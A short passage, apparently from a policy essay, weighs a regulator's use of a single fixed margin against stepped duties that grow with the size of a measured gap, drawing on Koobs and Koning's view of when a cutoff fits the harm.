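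Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed margin is appropriate when the loss depends only on whether the true gap exceeds it. Few harms to users work that way, since a gap of 2.1 points is barely worse than one of 1.9. Duties that increase in steps with the size of the gap therefore fit the harm better than a single cutoff. But the regulator would still have to publish the steps before seeing any results, and defend several numbers instead of one.
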